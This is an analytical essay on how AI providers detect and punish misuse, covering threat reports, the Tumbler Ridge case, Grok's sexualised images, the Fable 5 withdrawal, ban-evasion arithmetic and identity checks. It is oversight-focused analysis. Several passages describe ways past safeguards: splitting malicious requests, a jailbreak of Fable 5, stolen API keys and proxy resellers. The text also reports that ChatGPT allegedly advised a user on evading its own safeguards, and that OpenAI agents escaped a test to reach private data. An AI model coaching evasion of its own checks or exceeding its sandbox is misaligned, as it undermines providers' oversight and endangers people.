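OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for several kinds of fraud. The case began with a lead from WhatsApp. Some members posed as lovers or investment experts, and others as police officers demanding fines. Much of this activity looks like ordinary use. A request to translate an affectionate message, for example, gives little sign that the sender is using a false identity.

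Once OpenAI had the lead, it found information in its records that the recipients of the messages could not have known. The network had used ChatGPT to make forged passports and legal notices. It also kept accounts of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI took these as possible signs that some of the scammers were themselves victims of trafficking.

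OpenAI says the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom reportedly lost thousands of dollars. It bases this on what the scammers wrote, which it could not verify. It doesn't say how many accounts were involved, how long they were active, or whether its classifiers had flagged any of them before WhatsApp got in touch. If they had not, OpenAI's automated monitoring missed the network and another company had to alert OpenAI to it.

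OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has similar gaps. It describes a network that posed as lawyers offering to recover scam victims' money. By the time OpenAI published the report, the FBI had already warned the public about the same scheme. But another case shows that a provider can learn a lot by accident. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

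A small discovery can also expose a much larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators started with some AI-generated social media posts and went on to find a supposed expert institute whose website contained copied academic work and an index that made Russia look good. Investigators can sometimes check such findings against public material. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), they matched text and images made with ChatGPT to posts on X and found that most of the posts got little or no visible response.

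Detection can still be slow. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI announced on 8 October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind an Iranian campaign. The campaign had placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real media outlets under the names of invented journalists. The first articles appeared in July 2025, about fifteen months before the announcement.

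### What a number of bans can prove

If these groups had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have received their requests. Victims, messaging services and the police might still have noticed the effects, but the provider of a closed model can sometimes see the preparation, which is otherwise the best-hidden part. In one case in Anthropic's September report, a group in Yemen was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Within hours of a test launch that apparently failed, the group asked Claude why. Government investigators, by contrast, usually have to reconstruct a weapons programme from recovered parts and public sources.

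Cases like these are good evidence that monitoring can find serious misuse, even by capable groups that try to hide it. They suggest that the second premise of the argument for closed release, that the provider recognises misuse, holds at least some of the time.

Reports of bans do not show how often providers catch misuse, because they leave out the total number of accounts used for misuse. If a provider correctly bans 900 accounts, it may have caught 90% of 1,000 such accounts or 1% of 90,000. An increase in bans can mean more misuse, better detection or more mistakes. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report are not typical and that it chose them because they were notable and new.

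The same report describes some failures. In one of the Chinese surveillance cases, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards worked less consistently when he divided the work into smaller pieces. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures, but it could report only misuse that it eventually caught.

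### How to estimate what monitoring misses

The most direct method is to plant test accounts that imitate a known kind of misuse, without telling the staff who run the monitoring, and count how many the company finds. If it finds 120 out of 200, its detection rate for that kind of misuse is about 60%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The test can also measure how long detection takes, which the reports on GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 leave out. Realistic test accounts are hard to make. Testers can only imitate methods they know about, and a new account without a normal history may be easier to spot than one that a criminal has used for months.

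A company could instead review a random sample of the accounts it has not flagged. This works for common kinds of misuse but fails for rare ones. In the earlier example, the classifier missed 100 misusers among nearly 100 million unflagged accounts. Reviewers who read 10,000 of those accounts would almost certainly find no misusers, which would show only, with 95% confidence, that there were no more than about 30,000 among the unflagged accounts. The reviewers would also have read thousands of innocent people's conversations.

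Tips from outsiders are an easier way to check how much misuse a provider catches, because they identify misusers independently of the provider's own systems. If outsiders correctly report 50 scam accounts in a year and the provider had already flagged 20 of them, its detection rate for that sort of scam is about 40%. The estimate covers only scams that outsiders notice, so it may not apply to less noticeable misuse. But a provider that receives tips from WhatsApp or its competitors already has much of the data it needs for the estimate.

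To estimate false positives, a provider could have a second team review a random sample of flagged and banned accounts without knowing the first team's decisions. This would show how many flags were wrong. To calculate a false-positive rate, the provider would also need to estimate how many legitimate accounts the system had checked.

Guru and colleagues give neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate for the monitoring that produced their 832 accounts. The companies' reports on GTG-1002, GTG-20006 and the Cambodian scam also omit both rates. In its September report, Anthropic does describe one systematic search of 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic does not say how many of those its systems had already flagged.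 That number would have given readers at least a rough detection rate for one kind of risky use.

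## What the terms forbid and how they are enforced

To stop misuse it has recognised, a provider needs a rule against it, the power to enforce that rule and the will to do so. A provider with the rule and the power may still lack the will. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, notes that Google told researchers it had taken no enforcement action under its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, although it ran its main models on its own machines and could have closed any account.

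### What the policies forbade in 2024

Klyman collected the usage policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. Twelve published the weights of their main models and 18 did not. He went through the policies line by line and counted 127 distinct uses that at least one policy prohibited.

The 30 policies varied widely in what they prohibited. Anthropic's listed 69 prohibited uses and Perplexity's listed 12. Disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies and harm to children in 21, but only seven policies mentioned weapons. Nine startups banned political uses such as campaigning, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. But all 30 policies banned illegal content, so a use could be prohibited even if a policy didn't list it.

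Open developers' lists of prohibited uses were slightly longer, averaging 24.5 items against 20 for closed developers. This seems to contradict *PRISM*, which reused Klyman's data and found more restrictions for closed models in most categories of harm. *PRISM* used its own classification of companies as open or closed and compared them one category at a time, which may explain the disagreement. Neither result should carry much weight, because the lists varied so much between companies that a gap of 4.5 items could easily be chance, and a long list doesn't protect anyone unless it is enforced.

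Klyman found several obstacles to enforcement even for closed models. Users could often get around the technical safeguards. Cloud companies sold models from several developers, each with its own rules, and he saw little evidence that the companies enforced those rules. On Amazon's cloud, for example, Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other developers' policies on fewer than 60% of the 127 items. Strict enforcement could also harm some users. A ban on sexual content would stop a sex worker from using a chatbot to answer clients, and a ban on drug content could hinder a charity that helps people use drugs more safely.

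These findings describe 2024, and companies have rewritten their rules since. Anthropic, one of the nine startups that banned political uses, narrowed its ban in 2025 to uses such as deception and the targeting of voters. Other changes restrict the model's answers rather than what users may do. In October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and the weapons used in them. The limit applies whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so it also affects users who break no rule, such as a historian researching an attack.

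### Rules that protect the business

Some terms, such as a ban on fraud, protect other people, while others protect the company. In Klyman's sample, six developers forbade customers to train other models on their model's answers, and another 16 forbade them to build a competing service. In total, 22 of the 30 policies had a clause against competitors, and 21 explicitly banned harm to children. The comparison is a little unfair, because the general ban on illegal content covers child abuse material but not competition. Still, it fits Klyman's view that developers write these policies largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks.

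A more recent example is Antigravity, Google's programming tool. India TV News' *Google admits mistake after users report sudden account bans* reports that Antigravity's terms forbid customers to connect their subscription to certain outside tools, such as OpenClaw. Developers can use such tools by buying access through Google's API instead. One developer, Arlo Gilbert, reported losing his Google account shortly after he tested a paid plan with an outside tool, though the timing does not prove that the tool was the reason.

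It is hard to tell which kind of rule companies enforce more strictly. A developer who loses access over a billing rule complains on social media, while a fraudster usually keeps quiet and opens another account. The companies' threat reports have the opposite bias because they mostly cover spies and criminals. Neither the complaints nor the reports show how many breaches companies knew about but did not act on.

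### From refusal to withdrawal

Providers have a range of responses, from declining a single request to taking a model away from everybody.

| Response | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | ChatGPT declined to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister |
| Blocked request | A filter stops the answer or passes the request to a weaker model | Blocked requests to Claude Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 4.8 |
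| Warning | The provider tells the user about the breach | Google says it warns Gemini users before it disables the service |
| Suspension | The user loses access for a time | Google locked developers out of their accounts in late 2026 |
| Ban | The provider closes the account | OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025 |
| Police referral | The provider passes what it knows to the authorities | OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals in three months of 2026 |
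| Lawsuit | The provider asks a court to stop the misuse | Microsoft sued a group in 2024 over stolen access to image models |
| Withdrawal | Nobody can use the model | Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026 |

A provider can take these steps in any order, or several at once. Every step up to and including a ban affects only what the person does on that company's service. If the person is dangerous offline, only a referral gets the information to someone who can intervene.

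### The Tumbler Ridge account

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, and OpenAI flagged the account. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, about a dozen employees discussed the conversations. Some thought they might point to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

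OpenAI's threshold for a referral at the time was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said the conversations did not meet that threshold. The word "imminent" matters because someone can write about shooting people for days without mentioning a date or a victim.

Van Rootselaar then used ChatGPT through a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had a system for detecting users who returned after a ban for violent activity, but paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the company found the second account only after the police named her.

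Much of what people expect from closed release worked in June. OpenAI had a record of the conversations, recognised that they broke its rules, had people read them and closed the account. But this did not keep the user off ChatGPT, and the police did not learn what OpenAI knew until after the killings.

On 26 February, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* quotes much of the letter. OpenAI said it had relaxed its criteria "several months ago", after consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers could now identify a potential risk of imminent violence even if the user had not discussed a target, a method or a time. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the June account to the police if it discovered it today. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian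 police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out these commitments.

Global News asked when the criteria had changed and got no answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI changed them before February, it already had an account on record that met the new standard while the shooter was still alive. OpenAI would have had to review its earlier bans to notice. The letter's wording, about an account discovered today, doesn't make clear whether it did.

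Nobody knows what the authorities would have done with a referral, or whether it would have prevented the killings. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, believes they could have been prevented. But CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that the authorities had already dealt with Van Rootselaar several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. A referral would have added to what they already knew about her.

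The courts may decide whether OpenAI had a duty to alert the police. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts 38 cases over the shooting in one California federal court, including one that British Columbia filed in September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled them. It relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist. No court has yet held an AI company to the duty that the province claims. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police, but in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits. According to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, the company argued that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games.

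The shooter's ChatGPT conversations may provide more evidence. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December a judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep them sealed and ordered most of the material into the public record by 8 December, except for the passages on making weapons. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* says *Mother Jones* had reported in September that ChatGPT advised the shooter on getting around its own safeguards. If the logs confirm this, the model's refusals failed before the managers had a decision to make.

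### When to call the police

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for its self-reported count of referrals, which comes to roughly two a day. Without the number from an earlier quarter, readers cannot tell how much difference the new criteria made.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material for the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. US law requires the company to make those reports, but the company set its own threshold for reporting threats of violence. That is only part of the reason for the difference. The two problems may not be equally common, and software can often recognise a known image of abuse, while a person has to judge whether a violent message is a plan, a story or an outburst. Still, Eby, who wants a national standard, has a fair point when he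 says that companies should not choose their own reporting thresholds, especially if they face no consequences for missing one.

A lower threshold would send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anybody. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 users write about violence in a worrying way and ten of them will later attack someone. If reviewers refer the 200 who worry them most, and those include five of the ten, then 195 of the referrals concern people who would not have attacked anyone, and the other five attackers are missed. Because attackers are rare, false alarms are as hard to avoid here as they are for classifiers. An unnecessary visit from armed police can itself be dangerous for a teenager in a mental health crisis.

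OpenAI has started to add steps short of a referral. Bot Mutiny reports that ChatGPT will become more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats contain warning signs. OpenAI also plans to let it end conversations that fixate on violence. These measures harm an innocent user far less than a police visit does, but they also do less to stop a user who is planning an attack.

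### Sexualised images made with Grok

At Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had to judge what a private conversation meant. xAI did not have this difficulty with its model Grok, which replies to users publicly on the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes of children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly. xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children.

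The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so some of the 3 million images may have broken no rule, and it could not tell who had consented.

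On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images through Grok's replies. These users were easier to identify but could still make the same pictures. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still obtained sexualised images in some cases.

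xAI controlled the model, and the abuse was on public display, yet about two weeks passed before the company moved against the edits themselves. Better detection would not have made much difference. Closed release did allow one change to apply to every user at once, but it gave the company no reason to make that change before the public outcry.

### When the customer is a government

Large customers can negotiate the rules. Klyman notes that companies may sign custom contracts with unpublished terms, so a customer's contract may allow a use that the published policy forbids. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted the line in its policy that prohibited "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier.

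In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over the same sort of rule. Anthropic had supplied Claude for classified work on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Anthropic challenged the supply-chain label in court.

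Both sides have reasonable arguments. Governments answer to voters and courts, and many people would find it odd for a software company to decide what an elected government may lawfully do. But there is little law on AI surveillance, and a supplier does not have to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Whichever side is right, the terms are hard to enforce in a case like this. The developer may be unable to see whether a customer on an isolated network keeps to the terms, and it can hardly report that customer to the police. It can decline the contract, but the customer may then buy a similar model from a competitor.

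### Google's mistaken suspensions

Enforcement can also fail by punishing people who have done nothing wrong. In November 2026, developers who had been trying Google's new AI models reported that the company had locked them out of their whole Google accounts, including their email, files and photographs. Many blamed Gemini or Antigravity. Google investigated the best-known case, involving an engineer called Noah, and admitted a mistake. In a statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?*, it blamed an automated system that looks for hijacked accounts and said that Noah's use of AI had nothing to do with it. Noah agreed. According to IANS's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026), his account had been inactive for some time, and he thought activating a gifted trial had set off the fraud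 checks.

This case is therefore weak evidence of how Google enforces its AI rules, though it does show how much harm a false alarm can do. Google added that when a Gemini or Antigravity user does break the rules, it normally warns the user and then disables only that service. But TechRadar's *I'm not risking my Gmail account* reports that Google has revised Antigravity's terms so that a user who breaches them loses Antigravity and keeps the rest of the account. Under the old terms, Google could presumably disable more than Antigravity, whatever it normally did.

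The damage was large because one login opened so many services. A user quoted by TechRadar had lost ChatGPT and Claude accounts before and made new ones, but was unwilling to risk a Gmail account. A heavier penalty probably deters some misuse, but it also does far more harm when the provider is wrong. Google calls such errors rare but has not said how many people it wrongly locked out.

Some honest users also told each other that they would use Gemini only through throwaway accounts, or give it up. Throwaway accounts make a provider's monitoring less effective, because they make it harder to link activity to a person and make legitimate customers look more like the people the company is trying to catch. TechRadar describes a largely automated appeals process that does not tell users which rule they allegedly broke. Google has promised fewer false alarms and wider use of text-message checks,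 which would let people unlock their accounts themselves. The checks should help users whom Google mistook for hijackers, but not users whom a classifier wrongly flagged for misuse, because the identity of those users was never in doubt.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic switched both off for everybody three days later.

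The US Commerce Department issued the order behind this. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed with a US official that the department had sent it. The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the two models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. It did not bar Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it could comply at once only by cutting off all its customers.

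Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the weakness. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the government had reacted to a flaw that gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, while it was trying to get its most valuable product back on sale.

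The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after an absence of nearly three weeks. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier which, it says, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably innocent, in order to miss fewer dangerous ones, and the new classifier interrupts even more harmless programming work.

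The episode is the clearest demonstration so far that a provider can withdraw a closed model, since Anthropic removed Fable 5 from general use within hours. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model. It is also relevant to concerns that AI companies have too much power over access, because it shows that a government can take over that power with a single letter and need not publish its reasons.

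Withdrawal was also a crude remedy, because it cut off every customer, including businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software, over a flaw found by one group of researchers. If weaker models really could do the same work, an attacker could just switch to one. The new classifier dealt with the flaw without taking the model away from anybody, but it took time to train. Providers can also restrict access to known customers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This approach requires a provider to know who its customers are, and in June Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were American.

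## Whether a ban keeps a user out

A provider that cannot tell which country its customers come from will also struggle to notice when a banned user returns under another name. The fourth premise of the argument for closed release is that a provider's action lasts, which depends on what the action removes. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators respond to misuse by banning the accounts involved.

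### Accounts, people and organisations

Closing an account blocks only that login. To ban a person, a provider has to recognise them when they use another login, from an identity document, a payment card or their habits. Banning an organisation requires the provider to identify the accounts of everyone who works for it and refuse all of those people access.

One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts while using Claude to mass-produce fake political news. The Iranian malware developer described earlier used accounts in 16 "organisations", each with a single member. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for computer attacks may therefore belong to far fewer people.

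Most of an organisation's accounts may be harmless, which makes it hard to decide which ones to ban. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones, and eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work. If a provider closes only the account with the weapons work, the group can carry on with the others, but closing all nine also stops a lot of legitimate work.

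### How much access a persistent user keeps

Suppose a provider takes D days to detect a user and close the account, and the user takes R days to get back in. Each round lasts D + R days, and the user has access for D of them. Over many rounds, the share of time with access is

D ÷ (D + R)

If detection takes 20 days and return takes one, the user has access for 20 of every 21 days, or about 95% of the time. If detection takes one day and return takes ten, the user has access for one day in 11, or about 9% of the time. The table adds the two combinations in between. It also assumes, for illustration, that each return costs the user $20 in money and effort.

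| Days to detect | Days to return | Time with access | Returns per year | Cost per day of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 95% | About 17 | $1 |
| 20 | 10 | 67% | About 12 | $1 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | About 180 | $20 |
| 1 | 10 | 9% | About 33 | $20 |

The user still has access two-thirds of the time if only return gets harder, and half the time if only detection gets faster. For a user who starts with access 95% of the time, either halving the detection time or doubling the return time lowers that share only to 91%. Faster detection also makes each day of access more expensive, because each return gives the user fewer days. Many people would then give up, but the formula covers only a user who never does.

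The formula makes bans look more effective than they are, for two reasons. First, it assumes that users wait for a ban before they look for another account. A user who already has a spare account has an R of roughly zero and keeps almost uninterrupted access, however quickly the provider works. Alibaba did this by moving to a second pool of accounts. Second, the formula measures time instead of harm. In one case, suspected affiliates of the data-theft group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so detection within a day is too slow for an attack like that.

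On the other hand, the detection time D can fall after the first ban. Anthropic expected the Bangladeshi operator to try again, so it built detectors for that operation's habits. If the first detection takes 20 days but later ones take one, a user who always returns within a day will eventually have access about half the time instead of 95% of it. Returning users aren't always caught, though. OpenAI failed to spot the second Tumbler Ridge account.

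Real values for D and R are scarce. Anthropic's September report gives one for R, for the platform that served life scientists in countries where Claude is not available. In May 2026, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the platform's traffic. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform further through new subscriptions under new identities.

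The same report mentions an attacker who used one stolen credential for about three weeks. An attacker who kept access for 21 days and then took three days to return would have access about 88% of the time. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different groups, three days is a guess at what "within days" means, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable. Still, well-organised users probably have access for closer to 95% of the time than 9%.

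### New accounts, stolen keys and resellers

The most obvious way for a banned user to return is to open a new account. Anthropic found that many users hid their location and registered with details that were not their own. Someone who does this alone has to bear all the effort and expense of each new account.

A banned user can also get back in through somebody else's account. An API key is a secret string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the customer's account. Anyone with a copy can send requests as that customer. Businesses often expose keys by accident, for example in public code, and thieves search for them systematically. Anthropic says the stolen keys in its cases came from its customers' systems, not its own.

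A thief with a stolen API key can use the model at the victim's expense or sell the key to someone else. The thief's requests also attract less suspicion, because they seem to come from a business with a good record. Closing the account would also cut off the victim, so the provider has to separate the thief's requests from the owner's or get the owner to replace the key.

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who breaks into computers for political reasons) ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The targets were European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and the software companies that served them. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The hacktivist stole data that included about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions, and built a dark web search service where visitors could look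 up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name. An identity check on the accounts would not have prevented this, because their real owners would have passed it.

Customers of a proxy reseller don't need to find accounts of their own. The reseller opens large numbers of accounts under false identities, often with stolen cards, and also uses stolen keys. It forwards its customers' requests through one of its accounts and passes back the answers. When the provider closes that account, the reseller switches to another, and the customers may not notice. This reduces each customer's R to almost nothing and spreads the cost of new accounts over all of them. One reseller that Anthropic discovered had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. It shared infrastructure with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already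 banned.

Customers of these services take risks too. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

When Anthropic sees signs of resale, or of use from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts whose holders don't provide it. It also tries to trace networks of accounts to the organisation behind them and remove them together. A reseller that loses all its accounts at once has nothing to switch to, but Anthropic does not say how long the networks stay down, and the life scientists' platform recovered quickly from this kind of action.

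### The intruder who wanted an unreleased model

Restricting a model to a few customers seems to work better than a ban, at least in one case. An intruder whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 broke into a system that an AI vendor used for evaluations. The intruder was a Russian speaker with a history of stealing data from hotel-booking and financial companies. They took the vendor's keys for several providers' models and used them in further attacks. They then targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of reaching a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. They tried more than a dozen approaches, and according to Anthropic all of them failed.

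The same attacker could therefore reach models on general sale but not the restricted one. A likely reason is that few accounts, if any, outside Anthropic had permission to use it. Suppose 1% of customers expose a key each year. If 10,000 customers can use a model, a thief could find about 100 working keys a year. In April 2026, only about 40 organisations were getting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). At the same rate, the chance that any of 40 customers exposes a key in a given year is about one in three. The provider can also watch 40 customers more closely than 10,000.

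This is only one case, reported by Anthropic itself, and the company might not have noticed an intruder who succeeded. Anthropic also says it found no malicious activity on its Fable or Mythos models while investigating the computer attacks in its September report, which covers the period up to August 2026. That would be expected if restriction worked, but it could also be because Mythos had few users and Fable had strict filters and had been on general sale for only about two months.

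### What the providers check

Identity checks can extend some of this protection to models with many more users. In April 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to verify the organisations that use its API. Singh, in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, reports that it asked for a government-issued ID in return for access to the most advanced models. Under the current rules, set out in *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may check the business, the person, or both. A business gives its legal name, address and registration number, and may have to supply official documents. A person shows a physical ID and sometimes takes a selfie. Those who pass can use certain models, features and programmes, and those who fail keep the access they already had.

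Each person can verify only one account or organisation, though the rule used to be looser. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer whose business had failed the check learned that he would have to use a different ID or wait 90 days. For a banned user with a single ID, the old rule made R, the time needed to regain access, 90 days for any model behind the check. Even if detection took 20 days, the user would have had access only 18% of the time. Under the current rule, R is the time it takes to get somebody else's ID.

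Anthropic has gone further with its *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026. On the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models it covers, each tier reduces the safeguards against computer attacks and leaves the other safeguards in place.

| Tier | What Anthropic checks | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | The person's or business's identity, their security work, basic account security | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities |
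| Red Team Access (organisations only, up to 75 users) | As above, plus proof of a genuine testing team and stricter account security | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack tools |
| Specialized Access (organisations only, up to 25 users) | As above, plus an in-depth review together with the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

Some of the rules address the ways a banned user can return. Defense Access accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it accepts no API keys. The higher tiers require customers to turn API keys off. An expiry date limits D even if the provider detects nothing, so the attacker who used one stolen key for three weeks would have lost it within seven days. To prevent resale, the program requires members to get separate approval before using it to serve clients, and Anthropic does not yet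 approve products that let clients prompt the model themselves.

OpenAI started a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and in August it divided its Daybreak programme for defenders into two tiers. Members of Daybreak Blue do verified defensive work and get fewer refusals from several models. Daybreak Red requires stronger verification and allows offensive testing. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that when OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September, it planned to let only a limited group of testers use the model's full cybersecurity abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, linked this caution to an earlier incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test and reached private data at Hugging Face. OpenAI now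 keeps Astra's standard safeguards for Blue members and relaxes them for Red members.

Anthropic has widened access to Mythos well beyond April's small group of organisations. By October an individual could apply for Mythos models through Defense Access by passing an identity check, describing their security work and accepting the terms. Anthropic aimed to decide within two days. Access for individuals carries more safeguards than access at the higher tiers, but the protection from having few customers shrinks as their number grows.

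There is little evidence that these checks reduce misuse. In describing their schemes, neither company says how many applicants it has turned away, how many verified customers it later caught misusing a model, or whether banned users now take longer to return. The best evidence is GTG-50020's failure, but passing an identity check would not have given anyone access to the model involved. Either company could learn more by comparing how soon banned users return to models with and without a check.

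### The case against checking identities

Criminals can get past identity checks. GTG-50020 had defeated the checks at exchanges and marketplaces, partly by exploiting real people's identities. But a check can still help by making each return more expensive. Suppose it raises the cost of returning after a ban from $20 to $200. A user caught every 20 days would then pay $10 per day of access, and one caught daily would pay $200. Paying $200 a day might be too much for a small-time fraudster, but an intelligence service could easily afford it.

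A genuine identity does not guarantee good intentions either. One attacker in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have earned bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. Bug bounty hunters are among the people Anthropic invites to apply for Defense Access. Verification would probably not expose such a person in advance, but it would let the provider link the misuse to a name and recognise the person if they applied again.

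The checks also keep out people who have done nothing wrong. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer failed verification because of a mismatch in the language of a document, and OpenAI's support staff said they could not allow another attempt. In another thread, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a long-standing customer complains that the company refused access without giving a reason, even though a scan had confirmed the ID was genuine. People who pass have little reason to post, so these threads do not show how common such failures are. OpenAI says that some applicants can retry or appeal, but that staff cannot override a result or give details of a decision.

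Anthropic is more forgiving, allowing several attempts at the identity check and letting people rejected from the Cyber Verification Program reapply after seven days. But for Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs, among other things, a year-old business registration and two certified testers. A talented newcomer may therefore wait longer for access than an attacker with a stolen login. Defenders may still be worse off without such programs. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them were already meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

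ID checks also raise privacy concerns. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that when Anthropic began asking some users for ID, they worried about what else the company might do with their data. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company uses the data only to confirm who people are and to meet its safety and legal obligations, and never to train models. A contractor called Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

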